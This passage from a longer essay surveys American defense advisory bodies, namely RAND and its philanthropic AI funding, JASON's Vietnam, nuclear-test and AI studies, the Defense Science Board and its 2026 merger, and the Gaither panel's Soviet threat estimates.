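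RAND looked for more sponsors, including other defense offices and, from 1968, New York City. Having more sponsors made it easier for RAND to survive a quarrel with the Air Force, but it also meant more contracts for particular studies, which usually leave researchers less choice than the original broad grant. RAND's people also advised in other settings. Willis Ware led a study of computer security for the Defense Science Board, and Wohlstetter took part in later disputes about the Soviet threat.

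The Vietnam War tested whether RAND's employees could disagree in public. In October 1969 six of them, including Daniel Ellsberg, published a letter calling for American withdrawal within a year, but they could not show readers the secret evidence behind their opinion. RAND held a copy of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions on Vietnam that McNamara had ordered. Ellsberg, who had helped write it, began photocopying it that same month. The New York Times started publishing the documents in June 1971.

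The Pentagon responded by tightening its control over secret papers at RAND. Ellsberg had used access that the government gave him for research, so officials understandably feared another leak. But the controls also affected colleagues who had leaked nothing. Rowen, RAND's president since 1967, left in 1972. The Air Force kept its contract with RAND, and in 1976 Project RAND became Project AIR FORCE.

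### Who pays for RAND's work on AI

RAND now also advises the government on AI, partly with money from philanthropists. The main donor is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, which recommends grants for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), a grant notice from the couple's foundation, lists $5.5 million in April 2023 for research and for training in technology policy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million that October, part of it for a center on China.

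RAND later received $2.5 million (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*, 2024), $6 million (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*) and another $2.5 million (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, 2025), bringing the total for the five gifts to $27 million.

Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend each gift. The Air Force gave RAND similar freedom in the 1940s, with a similar limit. Open Philanthropy made several of the gifts as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so it could influence which subjects RAND studied without dictating any conclusions.

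The money became controversial after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarizes a Politico investigation that connected RAND's role in the drafting to its Open Philanthropy funding. Moskovitz was also an investor in Anthropic, a company the order would regulate. Matheny served until December 2023 as one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, then stepped down to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

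Members of Congress objected too. Staff of the House Science Committee worried about a plan by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with RAND on AI safety, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency "maintains scientific independence in all of its work". Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 that RAND seemed to have had an "outsized role" in drafting the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

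RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied to Politico that RAND exists to study the important topics of the day and share its research. A RAND spokesperson later said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had openly said that RAND assisted the White House, so the dispute is over how much it wrote. RAND routinely helps officials turn research into policy, and the White House was free to reject its suggestions. But in 1951 the Air Force both paid for the basing study and received it, and everyone involved knew what the Air Force wanted. In 2023 a private donor supported RAND and the White House used its advice, so officials had to know about the donor's interests to judge that advice.

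While Open Philanthropy was paying for its research on AI risk, RAND published at least one finding that did not suit the donor's concerns. In January 2024 its researchers reported an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some without. The plans made with a model were not measurably better. The result applies only to the models of 2023, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

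President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Pentagon remains a far larger source of money for RAND than the AI donors, with a $452.5 million task order of July 2026 worth about seventeen times the five gifts together. The gifts probably matter much more to the AI researchers than to RAND as a whole, because the $6 million went to a single center.

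## Part-time academic advisers: JASON

JASON's members have university jobs and work for the government for only a few weeks a year, mostly in summer. Unlike RAND's researchers, who depended on their sponsors for a living, none of them would lose a career if the Pentagon disliked a report.

The group began partly as a business venture. In the late 1950s, many academic physicists spent their summers consulting on Pentagon projects through defense contractors, who earned about twice as much from the work as the physicists did. A few physicists at Berkeley decided to form their own company, Theoretical Physics Incorporated. Charles Townes, a Columbia physicist then at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), persuaded them to work instead within IDA, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, approved $250,000. According to Palladium's *When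 Elite Physicists Advised Washington*, about 80 percent of the scientists they invited joined, and all were friends of the founders. They set up the group in December 1959 and began work in 1960.

Because some JASON members had made radical political statements, Townes proposed a panel of senior advisers, about three-quarters of them well-known conservatives, including Edward Teller. If anyone attacked JASON's politics, as Oppenheimer's enemies had attacked his, the panel could vouch for the group.

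### How the arrangement works

In the early years, members went to Washington each spring for classified briefings, chose the problems they wanted to study, and met again in July for about six weeks. They can still decline a task, which protects them from lending their names to a conclusion an agency has already reached. But each study needs an agency to pay for it, and that agency owns the report. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, cites an unclassified 2016 study of crop forecasting that the Department of Agriculture refused to release.

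Members choose their successors, so a sponsor cannot fill the group with supporters of its programs. But the founders chose people like themselves, nearly all of them physicists, and added few others in the first decade.

A university salary makes it easier for an adviser to turn down a sponsor, but it doesn't entirely remove the Defense Department's influence. In 1964 the department provided more than 20 percent of Caltech's budget, and MIT received twelve times as much defense money as Caltech.

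Security clearances give JASON members access that few other professors have, but also limit what they can say publicly about their work. For their 1966 study of supply routes in Vietnam, members heard from the service chiefs, the CIA, the American ambassador to Laos and an officer who had commanded secret operations there. In a note on Ann Finkbeiner's 2006 history of the group, FAS observed that JASON's impact was "hard to assess" because the group did not publicize its membership and most of its reports were classified.

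A managing contractor arranges the meetings, secure rooms and payments, so members don't have to become government employees. IDA did this until 1973. SRI, a research institute in California, then took over, followed in 1981 by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. Physics World dates MITRE's role from 2002, but MITRE had already issued *U.S. Special Operations Command*, the report of a 1990 summer study by Cornwall, Dyson and colleagues. JASON is vulnerable because the whole group depends on one contract, and officials can close it by letting that contract expire.

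### The sensor barrier

In March 1965 the United States began regular bombing of North Vietnam, partly to stop men and supplies from reaching the South. JASON studied the results and concluded that the bombing was futile. Nearly 100,000 North Vietnamese worked full time on repairs, and four or five times as many worked part time, so they fixed the damage as fast as American aircraft caused it. One JASON report found that the bombing had "strengthened popular support of the regime".

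The evidence from Laos, where much of the supply route ran, was similar. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) reported that attack flights over southern Laos had risen from about 500 a month in 1965 to 5,000 a month in 1966. Pilots destroyed 46 trucks in 1965 and 421 in the first quarter of 1966, or about one truck for every 36 flights that quarter. Only some 600 trucks operated in Laos at any time, so if these counts were right, North Vietnam lost the equivalent of 70 percent of them in three months and kept the supplies moving. Road crews sometimes left bomb craters open by day to make a road look impassable, then bridged them at night.

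McNamara was interested in a physical barrier as an alternative to the bombing. A group working alongside JASON found that a fence would need too many troops in very difficult terrain. Deitchman and colleagues instead designed a barrier that aircraft could lay and maintain. One zone, about 100 by 20 kilometers, would target people on foot near the border between North and South Vietnam and extend into Laos. Another, 100 by 40 kilometers, would target trucks.

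On the foot trails, mines would close off alternative routes, and microphones would pick up the explosions when someone tried to cross. On the roads, microphones about a mile apart would listen for engines. Patrol aircraft would monitor the signals day and night and call in cluster-bomb strikes. Other aircraft would then replace the mines. The authors estimated what the first version would need.

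| Component | Quantity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Small "Gravel" mines | 20 million a month | Deny ground to people on foot |
| Aspirin-sized "button bomblets" | Possibly 25 million a month | Make a noise underfoot for the sensors to hear |
| Acoustic sensors | 1,600 a month | Detect explosions and trucks |
| Cluster bombs | 10,000 a month | Attack people and vehicles the sensors had detected |
| Patrol aircraft | 68 | Monitor the sensors |
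| Strike flights | 500 a month | Deliver the attacks |

The operating cost was about $800 million a year, mostly for mines and cluster bombs. That figure excluded factories, aircraft and aircraft losses.

The authors expected the North Vietnamese to sweep the mines, fool the sensors and lure aircraft into ambushes, perhaps within a few months, so they thought the first version of the barrier was worth installing only if engineers kept improving it. They warned that it would be hard to tell whether the barrier was working, because supplies already in the South would hide its effect. They recommended that a task force spend several months on experiments before the government committed itself.

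McNamara flew to Cape Cod to discuss the study with JASON's members, then approved the barrier sooner than they wanted and against the advice of skeptical officers. The barrier had two parts. Near the border, troops began a line of cleared ground and strongpoints but never finished it. In Laos, the Air Force dropped sensors along the trails and relayed their signals to a computer center in Thailand.

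The results are disputed. The sensors were unreliable, and the Air Force resented a computer operator telling its pilots what to bomb. But the sensors helped in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, where about 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded 5,000 Marines. A Marine officer later told Congress that American casualties would have been twice as high without them. Khe Sanh was an easier test than the trails, because the attackers had to gather within range of the base. In Laos, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed huge numbers of trucks, but the CIA discounted most of the claims. North Vietnam still moved enough men and equipment to launch a major offensive with tanks in 1972.

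JASON had a large effect on the barrier, although the authors admitted that the basic idea was not new. They wrote that part of their contribution was to "start with the idea that this could be done". Starting with that idea is useful for engineers but makes them poor judges of whether to proceed. JASON had less effect on the bombing. It convinced McNamara, who copied lines from one of its reports into a memo to President Johnson, but Johnson did not stop the bombing until November 1968, after McNamara had left.

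### The case against tactical nuclear weapons

In the spring of 1966 Freeman Dyson, a Princeton physicist, heard a senior Pentagon figure suggest that American forces "toss in a nuke" now and then to keep the enemy uncertain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the remark appalled Dyson and three other JASON members, and they decided to study what nuclear weapons would do in Vietnam, though nobody at the Pentagon had asked them to.

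Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, considered only attacks on military targets and said they wanted to avoid political and moral judgments. They first assumed that only the United States would use nuclear weapons. Bridges and airfields were good targets, but troops were hard to find. In one American exercise, the crew of a fast observation plane searched for military units on eight flights and spotted none.

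Nuclear explosions could also block forest trails by knocking down trees. The JASON scientists guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate, 50,000 men could reopen about 2,800 miles in a month. Further explosions in the same forest would do little, since "a tree can only be blown down once".

They then considered using fallout as a barrier. Suppose that bombs spread Y megatons' worth of radioactive fission products evenly along a front L miles wide. A man who crosses at V miles per hour, T days after the explosion, receives a dose of roughly

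60,000 × Y / (L × V × T^1.2) rem,

where a rem is a unit of radiation dose. The depth of the barrier drops out of the formula, because in a deeper barrier the fallout is thinner but the crossing takes longer.

The paper assumed that soldiers would accept a dose of up to 40 rem. For the barrier to still give that dose to a soldier walking across it after two weeks, the United States would need one megaton for every 20 miles of front, renewed every two weeks. A 100-mile barrier would take 130 megatons a year. With a wind of 15 miles per hour, people living 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem in each two-week period, or about 400 rem a year if the wind blew towards them half the time. That is ten times the dose of a soldier who walked across the barrier. The paper called this a lethal threat. That may be slightly too strong, since a dose spread over a year does less harm than the same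 dose at once, but the United States would still have had to evacuate any friendly population.

War games had made nuclear weapons look more useful. Each weapon killed an average of roughly 970 enemy soldiers in one RAND game and 670 in another. In games at the Research Analysis Corporation, which worked for the Army, the figure was about 100. Dyson and colleagues trusted the lower number because the Corporation's players let the enemy react intelligently, whereas RAND had 310,000 men march through mountain passes within days. They thought any of the games would end in stalemate if it ran for years. Replacing the existing bombing campaign with a nuclear one would take about 3,000 weapons a year, and porters with bicycles would still get through.

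Finally, the authors dropped the assumption that the enemy had no nuclear weapons. American forces were concentrated in 14 bases with about 70 target areas. If guerrillas attacked all of these areas at once with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons supplied by the Soviet Union, American fighting power in Vietnam would be "essentially annihilated". Coordinating such an attack would have been very difficult, and the authors thought a few scattered attacks more likely, but these would also have caused very high casualties. The United States thus had much more to lose from a nuclear exchange than its enemies did.

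The four men disliked the idea of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam before they started, so readers had reason to check their assumptions. Most of the argument is easy to check and does not depend on their morals. They eventually discussed politics too, and concluded that the political effects of using the weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic", as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*. The study probably changed little. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* acknowledges that most military experts already opposed their use there, although usually by intuition. Those experts could, however, use its numbers against anyone who revived the idea.

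### The protests

The Pentagon Papers made JASON's Vietnam work public in 1971. Forty-nine faculty members at Columbia University signed a petition demanding that colleagues leave either JASON or the university. Someone set fire to one member's garage, and someone painted "war criminal" on the street outside another's house. In Paris in 1972, protesters stopped Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate and an author of the barrier study, from lecturing. Many members quietly left the group.

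Deitchman and colleagues had hoped that the barrier would reduce the fighting and the casualties, and they placed it in country that they called "virtually unpopulated". But their report also gives the region's population as up to 20 people per square mile. At that density, the zone for foot traffic alone could have held 15,000 people, who would have been surrounded by millions of mines.

A second defense was that scientists inside the system could stop bad ideas. The bombing and nuclear studies were good evidence for this, but the nuclear study remained secret until 2003, so its authors could not cite it to protesters. Henry Kendall, another author of the barrier study, also took his arguments outside the government when he helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969, a group that campaigns publicly on weapons and other technical issues.

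### Guide stars and small nuclear tests

JASON's best-known invention, an artificial star for correcting telescope images, came from a summer study in 1982. Moving air blurs a telescope's view. A flexible mirror can correct the blur if there is a bright point of light near the target to measure it by, but few stars are bright enough. William Happer, a Princeton physicist, proposed making an artificial star by using a laser to light up sodium atoms about 90 kilometers overhead.

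WUWF's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* notes that the Air Force developed the technique and uses it to photograph spy satellites. JASON's effect is clear here because it gave a willing customer an idea that threatened nobody's program. But secrecy delayed the benefit to astronomy. Two French astronomers independently published a similar idea in 1985, and the Air Force's work stayed secret until 1991.

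The 1995 study of small nuclear tests was more contentious. Governments were negotiating a complete test ban, and Pentagon officials wanted an exception for explosions of up to about 500 tons, a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. A JASON panel led by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, joined by four experienced specialists from the weapons laboratories, examined what such tests would add. In a modern weapon, a little fusion gas boosts the first, fission stage. A 500-ton test would show whether the gas had begun to burn, which would help engineers check an altered or rebuilt weapon. But the panel thought such tests would be really useful only if they continued indefinitely, and a treaty that allowed this would not be a complete ban. It also found that the existing weapons were reliable and that even smaller nuclear tests had little value.

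On 11 August 1995, within days of the panel's summary, President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear tests of any size. The study made it easier for him to overrule the Pentagon, but he also needed the support of the weapons laboratories' directors, who were to receive a large program of experiments and computer simulation in place of testing. The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 and it has never come into force, so Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* overstates the study's effect when it says that the study helped the treaty "become reality".

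### Dependence on a sponsor

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office for long-range research, was JASON's main sponsor until 2002. It ended its support after JASON refused its request to admit three people from the technology industry. DARPA's concern was reasonable, since physicists were no longer the obvious experts on many of the Pentagon's problems. But if DARPA could appoint three members, it could appoint more, and JASON would have lost control over its membership, which was its main protection. A more senior Pentagon research office took over the sponsorship.

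That office's successor dropped JASON in 2019. On 28 March, three days before the main contract expired, officials told MITRE that they were cancelling the competition for a new one. They wrote that they now needed only one study, so a standing contract did not make "economic sense". Other agencies also ordered studies through that contract, and JASON could not operate on a single study. According to Inside Defense, the program had cost about $35 million over the previous five years. That is $7 million a year, or roughly $500,000 to $700,000 for each of the usual 10 to 15 studies. The Pentagon was requesting $104 billion for research and engineering at the time.

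The saving was so small that observers looked for another motive. Palladium blames Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, who had quarreled with JASON over missile defense in the 1980s. It also points to JASON's unwelcome finding that noises American officials had recorded in Havana came from crickets, not a Russian weapon. Both explanations are plausible but unproven. Aftergood's source, an official who knew the contract well, did not know the reason.

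The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had two JASON studies pending, stepped in with a $5 million contract. An agency spokesman said it "cannot afford a contractual gap", according to the International Business Times' *Will JASON Group Find New Sponsors After Pentagon Ends Academics Contract*. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reports that the agency later extended the contract by up to a year.

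In December 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to restore the old arrangement, under its acquisition office instead of Griffin's, according to FAS. MITRE, the only bidder, won a new contract in February 2021 worth up to about $47 million. JASON survived because it had supporters in Congress and a second customer, the nuclear weapons agency. Being rescued by that agency was awkward, however, because JASON was then reviewing the agency's work on aging plutonium.

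The Pentagon has since resumed its support. GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) reports that it raised the contract's limit in March 2026. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* records a one-year management order to MITRE that month, worth up to $7 million. In May officials invited nonprofit and university research centers to express interest in managing JASON next, excluding ordinary companies because of "the need for unbiased research". MITRE's main contract closed to new orders on 27 August. No successor contract was publicly known by early December, but the one-year order should support the group until about March 2027.

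### JASON on artificial intelligence

In January 2017, JASON published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, a study for the Pentagon. JASON credited recent progress in AI mainly to deep learning, in which engineers train large networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. It also warned that these networks were hard to verify, explain or protect from deliberate deception, and advised the Pentagon to fund research on those weaknesses before relying on the networks in weapons.

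The study put much less emphasis on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad, humanlike abilities. It described research on such systems as a small field that was not advancing quickly, and recommended only modest Pentagon spending on it. It also reported that most computer scientists thought talk of an existential threat from AI was uninformed.

The study's warnings about reliability still apply, since developers cannot yet fully explain or verify their models, but its judgment about general AI has aged badly. It treated deep learning and general intelligence as largely separate subjects. Within a few years, companies had used deep learning to build language models that could write software, do mathematics and answer questions in almost any field. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, appeared only five months after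 the study, so JASON could hardly have predicted the details. But the Pentagon needed an independent estimate of how fast the field might change, and JASON relied on the prevailing opinion among computer scientists.

In December 2017 JASON published a second AI study, *Artificial Intelligence for Health and Health Care*, for the health department. It recommended testing medical AI on data that differs from its training data, a sensible precaution for other kinds of AI too. JASON may have done classified work on AI since then. The public description of its 2021 contract, in HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, includes space systems, sensors, pulsed power and plutonium aging but does not mention AI.

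## A board inside the Pentagon: the Defense Science Board

JASON could decline a study and choose its own members. The Defense Science Board (DSB) had much less freedom because it was part of the department it advised. Pentagon officials founded it in 1956, appointed its members, set most of its questions and received its answers. By 2026 the board had 32 seats, plus seven for people such as the heads of the armed services' advisory committees, according to the encyclopedia entry *Defense Science Board*. It did most of its work through temporary task forces, which could include non-members.

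### From a request to a report

A study begins with a memo called the terms of reference, in which a senior official, the sponsor, sets out the questions. The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023), for example, created a task force on generative AI. The sponsor, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked which AI technologies suited military use, how they might fail or come under attack, how to prevent unintended harm, and how AI could speed up the development of new technology. The task force had at most twelve months.

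The memo assumed that the Pentagon would adopt generative AI. Members could still have reported that a particular use was too dangerous, but the sponsor had not asked them whether the department should delay adoption.

The task force could request documents and interviews from any part of the Pentagon, and the board could store papers classified at the highest levels. But members had no access to the department's networks or email, so they depended on each office to send what they asked for.

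*Meetings*, a draft guide for members of the DSB's successor, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, describes the later steps. Members meet for several days a month, usually for about a year, and draft a briefing and a report. The full board votes on both and briefs the sponsor, who typically signs the report and sends it around the department. Several months of briefings for individual offices often follow. Under the 2023 terms, a task force could not take its findings to an official without going through the full board.

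The Defense Department does not have to act on the board's advice. The board's *Research & Development Strategy for the 1990s* (1990) carried a notice that its conclusions did not necessarily represent the department's official position, which left the members free to disagree with the department.

The sponsor thus chose the question and heard the answer first. Congress provided a partial check by ordering some studies itself, such as one on the Pentagon's test ranges and laboratories listed in the Defense Science Board's *Current DSB Studies*. According to the board's *DSB Reports*, anyone may read the unclassified reports, but some others require a government identity card, and the secret ones require a clearance.

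### Members from industry

Many members came from defense companies or had been senior officials. An engineer who has run a production line can often tell that a design will be late or too expensive when a university physicist may not. A former official knows which office will resist a recommendation. But the engineer's employer may want to sell the weapon being reviewed, and the former official may have started the program.

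The 2023 task force worked under the federal law on conflicts of interest, which generally bars government employees, including part-time advisers, from working on official matters that affect their own finances. Under the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Charter*, members stay out of individual purchases and receive only travel expenses. These rules can stop an executive from recommending his own company's radar, but they do less about an interest that many companies share. If members from several software companies advise the Pentagon to buy more commercial software, all their employers may gain even though no member has recommended a contract.

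### Ware's task force on computer security

Until the late 1960s, the Pentagon protected secrets on its computers mainly by isolating each machine. Operators usually ran one job at a time, and could erase the memory and remove the tapes before starting the next. By 1967, contractors and military centers were buying time-sharing computers, which switch between users so quickly that each seems to have the machine to himself. Users sat at terminals that could be far from the computer. Pentagon security rules prohibited such systems, but the department needed a way to use them.

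In October 1967 ARPA, now called DARPA, organized a task force under the authority of the Defense Science Board (DSB). Willis Ware of RAND chaired the task force. Its members included employees of IBM, Lockheed, MIT, the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The resulting DSB report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), covered accidents and deliberate attacks, but not physical assaults such as mob action.

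| Threat | How it could expose secrets |
|---|---|
| Accident | A hardware or software fault mixes one user's data with another's |
| Legitimate user | Someone with an account guesses the code for a file he may not see |
| Trap door | A programmer leaves, or deliberately builds, a way around the controls |
| Illegal terminal | An intruder intercepts a user's sign-off signal and continues the session |
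| Agent on the staff | An employee steals files or makes sabotage look like a malfunction |
| Eavesdropping | An outsider taps a line or records the equipment's electromagnetic signals |

A user who could only run fixed searches had few ways to attack the system, while one who could write programs had many more. The task force also warned that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test under every possible set of conditions.

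The members concluded that existing technology could make a shared computer acceptably secure in a "closed" environment, where all users had clearances and worked at guarded terminals on protected lines. They sketched a system that would check each person's clearance before opening a file. No existing technology could secure an "open" environment, which included people without clearances, unguarded terminals and unprotected lines. One machine could serve both environments only at different times, with strict procedures for switching between them.

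A secure system needed suitable hardware, guarded rooms and trustworthy staff as well as software controls. The task force recommended lifting the ban so that engineers could gain experience, and creating an expert body to certify each system. Lifting the ban also suited computer manufacturers, some of which had employees on the task force. But the task force's conclusion about open systems was unwelcome to anyone hoping to sell the Pentagon a single machine for all its users.

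Ware wanted industry to see the report because computer companies would eventually have to build the safeguards. The Pentagon instead classified it Confidential, the lowest level of secrecy, while admitting that everything in it could be found in "a well stocked technical library". Officials worried that readers would mistake it for government policy. Ware (2000) recalled in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a note on the report's history, that the report remained classified for nine years, and he credited it with launching computer security in the Defense Department.

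### Seitz's task force on secrecy

Less than five months after Ware submitted his report, another DSB task force concluded that the Confidential label was "probably useless, or even detrimental" for most military research. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, had asked it how long secrets lasted and how to reduce unnecessary classification. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the nine-member group, which included Edward Teller and the DSB's chairman, Gerald Tape. Several members had worked on secret weapons for much of their careers and were not generally hostile to secrecy.

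The Defense Science Board (1970) guessed that tightly controlled information stayed secret for perhaps five years on average, though in its summary it called even five years unlikely. It advised against relying on vital information staying secret for more than one year. The Board did not measure how long any set of secrets had lasted.

Some of their examples were weak. They said that American and Soviet secrecy had not long delayed the British and Chinese hydrogen bombs, but Britain tested its first in 1957 and China in 1967, about five and fifteen years after the United States. Neither date shows when the secret got out, because both countries also needed time to build factories and train engineers.

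The members had better evidence that secrecy slowed American research. The United States widened its lead in microwave electronics and computers after it released its wartime research in 1946. Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after a similar decision in the mid-1950s, and transistors developed quickly through mostly open research. Other causes, such as growing commercial demand, probably contributed, but the country did not obviously lose its lead in any of these fields because of openness.

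The task force thought the Pentagon could reduce the volume of classified scientific and technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent". Most research would be open, and officials would concentrate on protecting detailed designs and manufacturing methods. Each classified document would normally become public after one to five years, compared with twelve years for much of the Top Secret technical material at the time. The members made exceptions for subjects such as war plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of weapons in service. The 90 percent figure was their informed judgment, as they had studied only a few cases in detail.

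Some members wanted to abolish secrecy, even if the Soviet Union did not follow. They argued, for example, that the public could not properly debate Safeguard, the American missile defense system, without seeing the intelligence on Soviet weapons. The full group thought complete openness impractical because the country would not accept it.

The Pentagon adopted some of the task force's principles but not its numbers. In August 1970 it required senior officials to approve the classification guide for each development program. In October it told officials to weigh the benefits of openness against the benefits to an enemy, as the task force had recommended. Lieutenant General Robert Coffin repeated several of the task force's answers almost word for word at a 1971 seminar (National Classification Management Society, 1972), but he said "a limited number of years" where the task force had written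 "perhaps five years".

Coffin also reported that the Pentagon had reviewed more than 13,000 classification guides and changed about 7 percent of them. That review began in 1969, before the task force finished its work, according to *Statement by Mr. Joseph J. Liebling* (Liebling, 1972), congressional testimony by the Pentagon's head of security policy. Liebling also said that President Nixon had just shortened the automatic declassification period from twelve years to ten for Top Secret documents, eight for Secret and six for Confidential. All three periods were longer than the task force's five-year guideline. The task force may have influenced Nixon's order, but he had started his own review in January 1971, and the Pentagon Papers appeared that June.

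Coffin convincingly attributed the slow progress to officials facing much worse penalties for releasing something damaging than for keeping something harmless secret. The DSB could recommend a different balance between secrecy and openness but could not change those incentives. In 1985 another Pentagon commission found that decisions to classify still received "little scrutiny", according to *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*.

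### The 2026 merger

The DSB later studied autonomous machines. In 2012 a task force advised the Pentagon to stop ranking them by fixed "levels of autonomy" and to consider instead how people and machines would divide each task. In 2016 a larger study urged the department to adopt autonomous systems faster and prepare for enemies who used them. Both studies predate today's general-purpose AI models.

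Also in 2016, the Pentagon created a second board, the Defense Innovation Board, to bring in ideas from business. Its members included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* credits this board with recommending large-scale cloud computing and the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

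Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the merger of the two boards on 29 January 2026. The War Department blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delays. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised "clear answers, not more bureaucracy", as quoted by MeriTalk. The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board can have up to 40 members and has an annual budget of about $7.1 million. Its charter expires after two years unless the department renews it.

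Two permanent panels of up to 15 members each report to the full board. The panel on strategic options looks for technologies and strategies that would improve the balance of costs and benefits in American military operations. The panel on national security innovation studies how the Pentagon can use new technology and commercial methods.

By May the Department of War had announced 33 appointees, of whom 15 had doctorates and eight were retired military officers. They included Victoria Coleman and Steven Walker, both former directors of DARPA; Michael Anastasio, who had run both nuclear weapons design laboratories; Christopher Miller, a former acting defense secretary; and Shaun Maguire, a venture capitalist. Milan Nikolich, a physicist and former Pentagon official, became chairman. Many of the members had helped run the department they were advising.

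Congress had ordered the board's first two studies. One concerned faster and more secure delivery of software. In the other, members had to judge whether the missile test range at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific should join the Pentagon's list of major test facilities. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced three days of closed meetings in May on the Kwajalein study, on the grounds that secret and unclassified material were too closely connected to discuss separately.

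There is a reasonable case for the merger. Both boards advised on software and new technology, and the DSB's specialists could check whether an idea from business would work on a weapon. One board can also give an official a single recommendation instead of two that conflict. But an official can learn from conflicting advice that a question is still open. A single board also gives the under secretary more control, since he recommends its members, assigns many of its studies and receives its reports before the secretary does.

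Washington Technology noted that the Defense Innovation Board had met in public while the DSB met privately, and that the announcement did not mention which practice would continue. A former senior defense official told the same outlet that the first group of members was entirely white and mostly male, and that this would weaken the board's credibility with the public. As of April 2026, the draft members' guide included a question about how to register a dissenting opinion, but the staff had not yet written an answer.

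The former official also wanted the board to study "all aspects of AI", including ethics and energy use. In January the Pentagon had announced plans to bring its main AI offices more closely under Michael, who was trying to speed up their work. He could therefore end up commissioning a review of programs he supervised. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board lists generative AI among recent study topics, but no new AI assignment was publicly known by early December.

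## Outside estimates of the Soviet threat: from the Gaither Report to Team B

Unlike Willis Ware's task force, which could examine computers to learn how they leaked secrets, advisers who judged Soviet forces could not visit a Soviet missile base. They relied on intercepted signals, radar tracks, a few photographs and Khrushchev's boasts, and the Soviet government worked hard to mislead them. They also had to forecast what Soviet leaders would build, sometimes before those leaders had decided.

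A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that nothing is there when it covers more ground. Suppose the Soviet Union had 20 groups of eight launchers, scattered at random across the likely areas. Photographs of a tenth of those areas would have about a 12 percent chance of missing every group, so finding nothing would be weak evidence. If the photographs covered half the areas, the chance would fall to about one in a million. American coverage was thin in the late 1950s, which left plenty of room for threat inflation, meaning claims about an adversary's capability or intent that go beyond the evidence.

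### The Gaither panel

On 4 April 1957 the National Security Council ordered several studies of civil defense, one of them from the Science Advisory Committee. The committee set up a Security Resources Panel under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the Ford Foundation and had helped establish RAND as an independent corporation. The panel's main task was to determine how best to protect civilians in a nuclear attack, and whether shelters or air defenses would save more lives for the money. Its assignment also covered the deterrent value of American nuclear forces and the economic and political effects of any large change in defense programs. The members used this wider mandate to review most of American strategy.

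Gaither fell ill in September, and two businessmen, Robert Sprague and William Foster, took over. More than ninety people took part. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), a reprint of the report by Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production, lists employees of RAND, Bell Laboratories, Boeing, Lockheed, Hughes and Raytheon, as well as a banker and the president of CBS. Paul Nitze, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, helped write the final text. Many participants knew weapons well, but many also worked for companies that would gain from a larger defense budget.

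The Security Resources Panel (1957) reported on 7 November, a month after Sputnik. It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs carrying megaton warheads, and that the Strategic Air Command would be "almost completely vulnerable" to them. It also calculated that annual Soviet military spending might reach double the American level within a decade if it kept growing as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed flat. The panel urged the government to take more risks to gather intelligence on Soviet capabilities. It admitted having "too few solid facts" about them, which is hard to reconcile with its confidence about 1959.

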